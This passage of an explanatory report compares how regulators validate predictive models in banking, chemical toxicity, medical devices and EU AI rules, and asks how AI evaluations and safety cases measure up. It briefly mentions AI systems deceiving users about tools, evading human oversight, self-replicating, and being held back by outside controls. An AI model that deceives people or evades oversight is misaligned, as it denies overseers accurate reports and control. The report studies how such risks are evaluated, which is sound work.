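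### Bank supervision

For 15 years, the main American rules were the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually known as SR 11-7, from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The regulators named three core elements of validation: conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring, and outcomes analysis, which means comparing a model's output with what happened.

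The regulators expected banks to show that a model was conceptually sound by supporting its theory with published research and sound industry practice, and by comparing that theory with alternatives. For a credit model, this might mean giving reasons to think that people with large debts relative to their income default more often, and justifying the formula that links relative debt to default. The theory can be plausible without being settled, and it doesn't have to explain why each borrower defaults.

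Outcomes analysis includes back-testing, in which a bank compares forecasts with outcomes from a period it did not use to build the model. The regulators did not accept a test on held-out data as a substitute. A bank that sets aside a random tenth of its loans from 2005 can learn whether its model works on other loans from 2005, but not whether it will work in a recession. OpenAI did a back-test in this sense when it compared its forecasts with GPT-5.4's behaviour after release.

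One of the regulators' examples is value at risk, a forecast of how much a bank could lose by trading. If a bank's 99% figure for one day is $10 million, losses should exceed it on about 1% of days, or two or three of the 250 trading days in a year. If they exceed it on ten days in a year, the model is almost certainly wrong, because an accurate one would produce that many less than once in 1,000 years. The regulators also wanted banks to check whether these large losses cluster. Three in a year is about the expected number, but if all three fall in one week of panic, the model may be failing when the bank needs it.

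Other requirements that regulators set for banks would be useful for AI evaluations. When a bank adjusts a model, it should test both the old and new versions against later outcomes, and should expect to make further changes if the new one does no better. A developer who repairs a simulation after a bad forecast could likewise test both versions on the next release. The regulators also said that the people who validate a model should generally have no stake in the result. If a bank had too little data to validate a model before using it, they wanted the bank to say so and to limit the risk in other ways.

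In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced SR 11-7. The agencies kept its three elements but asked for less theory. They say that evaluating a model's theoretical construction "may be important for some models", while interpretability measures or a comparison with other models may be more practical for others. This change suits machine learning, where a bank may have a predictor with a good record but no theory to document. The guidance makes no such exception for outcomes analysis, though the form of that analysis still depends on the model and the available data.

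The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring the new guidance, although they may still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of models. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They excluded generative AI (such as chatbots) and AI agents because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC's notice to banks about the change, said the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of such systems.

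### Rules for AI agents in banks

On 4 November 2026, the OCC's bulletin *Super Intelligence* partly closed this gap by introducing a framework for bank examiners. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for artificial intelligence, so the framework covers ordinary chatbots and agents.

The OCC's framework (2026) suggests that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow. Technical sophistication matters less, since a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists seven factors for sorting uses into four levels of risk. They include how easily someone can reverse a decision, how independently the system acts and how well people can explain its output.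 Understanding the system is therefore one consideration among several, and a bank that doesn't understand a system can compensate by restricting what the system may do.

The OCC also recognises that a single validation before use may not be enough for a system that gives varying answers or changes when its supplier updates it. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), monitoring may need to cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. Monitoring rare events addresses a weakness of track records, but the framework sets no target for rare events or average performance and creates no enforceable requirements. A bank could satisfy an examiner with good controls without ever publishing or scoring a forecast of how its chatbot will behave.

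### Predicting chemical toxicity

Chemical regulators have gone furthest in saying what to do without a theory. Testing every substance on animals would be slow, expensive and cruel, so companies also use formulas that predict toxicity from a chemical's structure. One well-known type predicts how poisonous a substance is to fish from how readily it dissolves in fat. In 2004, the member countries of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, agreed that a formula offered to regulators should come with five things:

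1. A defined endpoint, such as the concentration that kills half the fish in four days.
2. An unambiguous algorithm.
3. A defined domain of applicability, meaning the chemicals for which the formula should work.
4. Appropriate measures of how well it fits known data, how stable it is and how well it predicts.
5. A mechanistic interpretation, "if possible".

The OECD's 2007 guidance says that, under the last principle, developers should consider whether a formula has a known mechanism and document what they find. The principle is not meant to exclude formulas without one, so a formula that predicts well and has a clear domain can still be acceptable.

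This arrangement depends heavily on how the domain is defined. Suppose a company has fitted the fish formula to simple alcohols and solvents. These substances mostly harm fish by building up in cell membranes, so their solubility in fat is a good guide to how poisonous they are. An insecticide may dissolve in fat equally well but also block an enzyme that nerves need, which would make it far more poisonous than the formula predicts. A domain defined only by a range of solubilities would wrongly include it. Chemists can exclude it because they know something about mechanisms, or because they have tested similar insecticides and seen the formula fail.

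The "if possible" is therefore a smaller concession than it seems. Regulators can do without a mechanism for a particular formula partly because chemists know a lot about how other substances cause harm. AI developers could also state a domain for each evaluation, such as English conversations of up to ten messages with a search tool. This would be better than a score alone, but they lack the chemists' background knowledge and could easily draw the boundary in the wrong place.

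A formula can also predict well in general but be unsuitable for a particular substance. In 2023, the OECD added checks on whether each prediction's inputs are correct, the substance is within the formula's domain, the prediction is reliable and the outcome is fit for the regulatory purpose. The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, requires companies to meet similar conditions before using a prediction instead of a test. Of the approaches compared here, this one has the clearest legal force over the predictor itself.

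### Medical devices and medicines

Engineers who simulate medical devices use a standard called V&V 40, which the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published in 2018. It starts with the question that someone wants to answer and the model's context of use, meaning the model's exact role in answering it. This is close to Parker's adequacy for purpose. The engineers then assess the model's risk from two things:

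- Model influence is how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence.
- Decision consequence is how much harm a wrong decision could do.

Higher risk requires stronger evidence. The standard lists 13 factors to consider, including errors in the code, the match between simulation and experiment, and the relevance of that experiment to the intended use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses the same approach in its 2023 guidance on simulations of medical devices. Most of these simulations rest on established physics, so the standard can focus on whether engineers have applied the theory well enough for the intended use.

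In January 2025, the FDA proposed extending the approach to AI models that aren't based on such physics. Its *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* covers models that produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of medicines. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Proposes Framework to Assess AI Model Output Credibility* (2025) lists the framework's seven steps. A company defines the question, defines the context of use, assesses the risk, plans how to establish credibility, carries out the plan, reports the results with any departures from the plan, and decides whether the model is adequate for that use. Credibility means trust in the model's performance in a particular context of use, so a company can't establish it once for every purpose.

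Suppose a drug trial uses an AI model to predict which patients are unlikely to have a dangerous reaction and can go home after a dose. The model wrongly clears two in every 100 patients who will have the reaction, so if it alone decides, those two go home. If patients must also pass a blood test that independently catches nine in ten of the model's mistakes, only one in 500 such patients goes home. The model is equally accurate in both cases, but it has less influence in the second, so the company could justify that use with less evidence. Likewise, a company whose model falls short can add other evidence or safeguards instead of improving the model.

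The framework describes how a company should decide how much evidence it needs, but it does not set a required error rate for each level of risk. Two reviewers could agree that a use is risky but disagree about whether 500 test patients are enough. The framework was still a non-binding draft, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026), a vendor's guide updated in October 2026.

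This approach is harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, because its developer would have to describe a context of use for a product people use for homework, medical questions and coding. It would suit a narrower question, such as whether a simulation can show that deception about tools is rare enough for release. The developer could then state how much the decision depends on the simulation and what would happen if the forecast were wrong.

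### The European code for general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show compliance in some other way. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026.

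Signatories promise that their evaluations of severe, large-scale risks will have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that a result is true in the test setting and isn't caused by a flaw in the method. In the earlier honesty test with 500 failed searches, a grader that counted every apology as an admission would undermine internal validity. External validity means that the result also holds outside the test. Reproducibility means that another team using the same data, code and conditions gets consistent results.

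These requirements are demanding if regulators take them seriously. OpenAI tried to measure one of them, external validity, for its forecasts, with mixed success. But the Code doesn't specify how much error is acceptable or require a theory of the model. A developer could argue for external validity by pointing to realistic test conditions, without checking any earlier forecast. The Code does require monitoring after release, and regulators could ask developers to use those observations for back-tests like the ones banks run, which would provide more direct evidence than a description of the test.

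The Code is more specific about documentation. Developers must give the EU's AI Office a report on each model that explains how they ran and scored their evaluations and includes at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples can reveal a confusing question or an obviously bad grader, but they are far too few to estimate an error rate. The developer must also justify its decision that the risks are acceptable and name foreseeable conditions that would invalidate the justification. These conditions are much like an OECD domain of applicability, but for a decision instead of a formula.

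### System cards and safety cases

The public usually sees a system card, a report that a developer publishes with a new model. It typically describes test results, known faults and safeguards, and explains why the developer thinks the model is safe enough to release. Developers choose most of the contents. OpenAI has included forecasts from deployment simulation, but readers can't check them without the observed rates.

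A safety case is more structured. Engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power use one to argue that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment, with evidence for each step. It resembles Kane's interpretive argument, with safety as the conclusion. Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four kinds of argument that an AI developer could make:

- The system is unable to cause a catastrophe.
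- Outside controls would prevent one even if the system tried.
- The system is trustworthy, so it would not cause one although it could.
- Credible AI advisers judge that the system is safe.

The first argument can rest largely on tests, provided that they bring out the system's full ability. If experts do their best to get a model through simple steps of a dangerous task and it still fails, it probably can't complete the whole task. The third argument needs much more, including evidence about why the model behaves well, so it gives supporters of theory their best case. The fourth argument relies on the advisers' judgement, which someone would then have to validate.

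A written safety case can still be unsound. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for some 30 years, and had missed serious dangers in its design. The long record had made them less careful about looking for evidence against their conclusion. AI developers write their own safety cases and want to release their products, so they are also tempted to assume their systems are safe, and those systems have a much shorter record.

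### How evaluations measure up

Most published AI evaluations would struggle to meet even the modest parts of these standards. The review by Bean and colleagues found that many language-model benchmarks lacked an agreed definition of what they measured or any reported validation. Its 29 expert reviewers counted a written rationale as validation, so some of the benchmarks that did report validation may have offered an argument without data. Only about 16% of the benchmark papers used statistical tests to compare models, so readers often couldn't tell a real difference from chance.

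*Measurement Without Validity*, an audit from August 2026, looks at tests of AI agents. Of 55 papers in its survey, 26 gave no measure of agreement between graders that corrects for chance. The correction matters most for rare behaviour. Suppose two graders each flag 1% of replies. If they flagged them at random, they would still agree on

0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 98.02% of replies.

A common correction divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible. If the graders actually agree on 99% of replies, the corrected figure is

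(0.99 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802) ≈ 0.49.

The audit proposes a minimum of 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system goes into use, so these graders would fail despite agreeing 99% of the time.

The author chose the 55 papers to illustrate different problems, so the share without such a measure can't be generalised to the whole field. The count of 26 is fairly reliable, because the author and three AI models, working independently, largely agreed on it. They agreed less about how many papers used an unsuitable measure, an incomplete one or none, and their estimates ranged from 61% to 84%.

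The audit also cites a study of ten well-known agent benchmarks. Seven had flawed tasks, seven had flawed ways of judging the outcome, and all ten left out information that readers needed. On one benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. A simple baseline would have exposed this failure of internal validity. Another study it cites compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the capabilities that matter under the EU's AI Act. None of the questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Developers test for some of these capabilities privately, so this is evidence only of a gap in what outsiders can check.

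AI evaluations are also less independent than bank regulators would expect. *The Benchmark Trap* describes how OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and then advertised its o3 model's results on it. OpenAI and Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, kept the arrangement secret until o3's release, and had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the questions. This doesn't show that the score was wrong, but a bank that let its model's developers secretly fund the test would find it hard to convince a supervisor that the validation was independent.

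The table compares the rules as they stood in November 2026.

| Rule | Status | Sound theory | Record of results | Fitness for a stated use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance, 2011 | Replaced in April 2026 | Expected, with support from research | Expected, including back-tests | Expected |
| US bank guidance, 2026 | Current but non-binding; excludes generative AI and agents | Important for some models | Expected, in a form that suits the model | Expected |
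| OCC framework for examiners | Current but non-binding | Explainability is one of seven risk factors | Testing and monitoring, scaled to the risk | Central |
| OECD principles for toxicity | In use; EU law sets similar conditions | Mechanism "if possible" | Measures of fit and prediction | Defined endpoint and domain |
| V&V 40 | Voluntary standard | Usually supplied by physics | Comparison with experiments, scaled to the risk | Central |
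| FDA framework for AI and medicines | Non-binding draft | No settled theory required | Evidence of performance, scaled to the risk | Central |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | Not required | Valid and reproducible evaluations, with no set accuracy | Justification for release and its limits |
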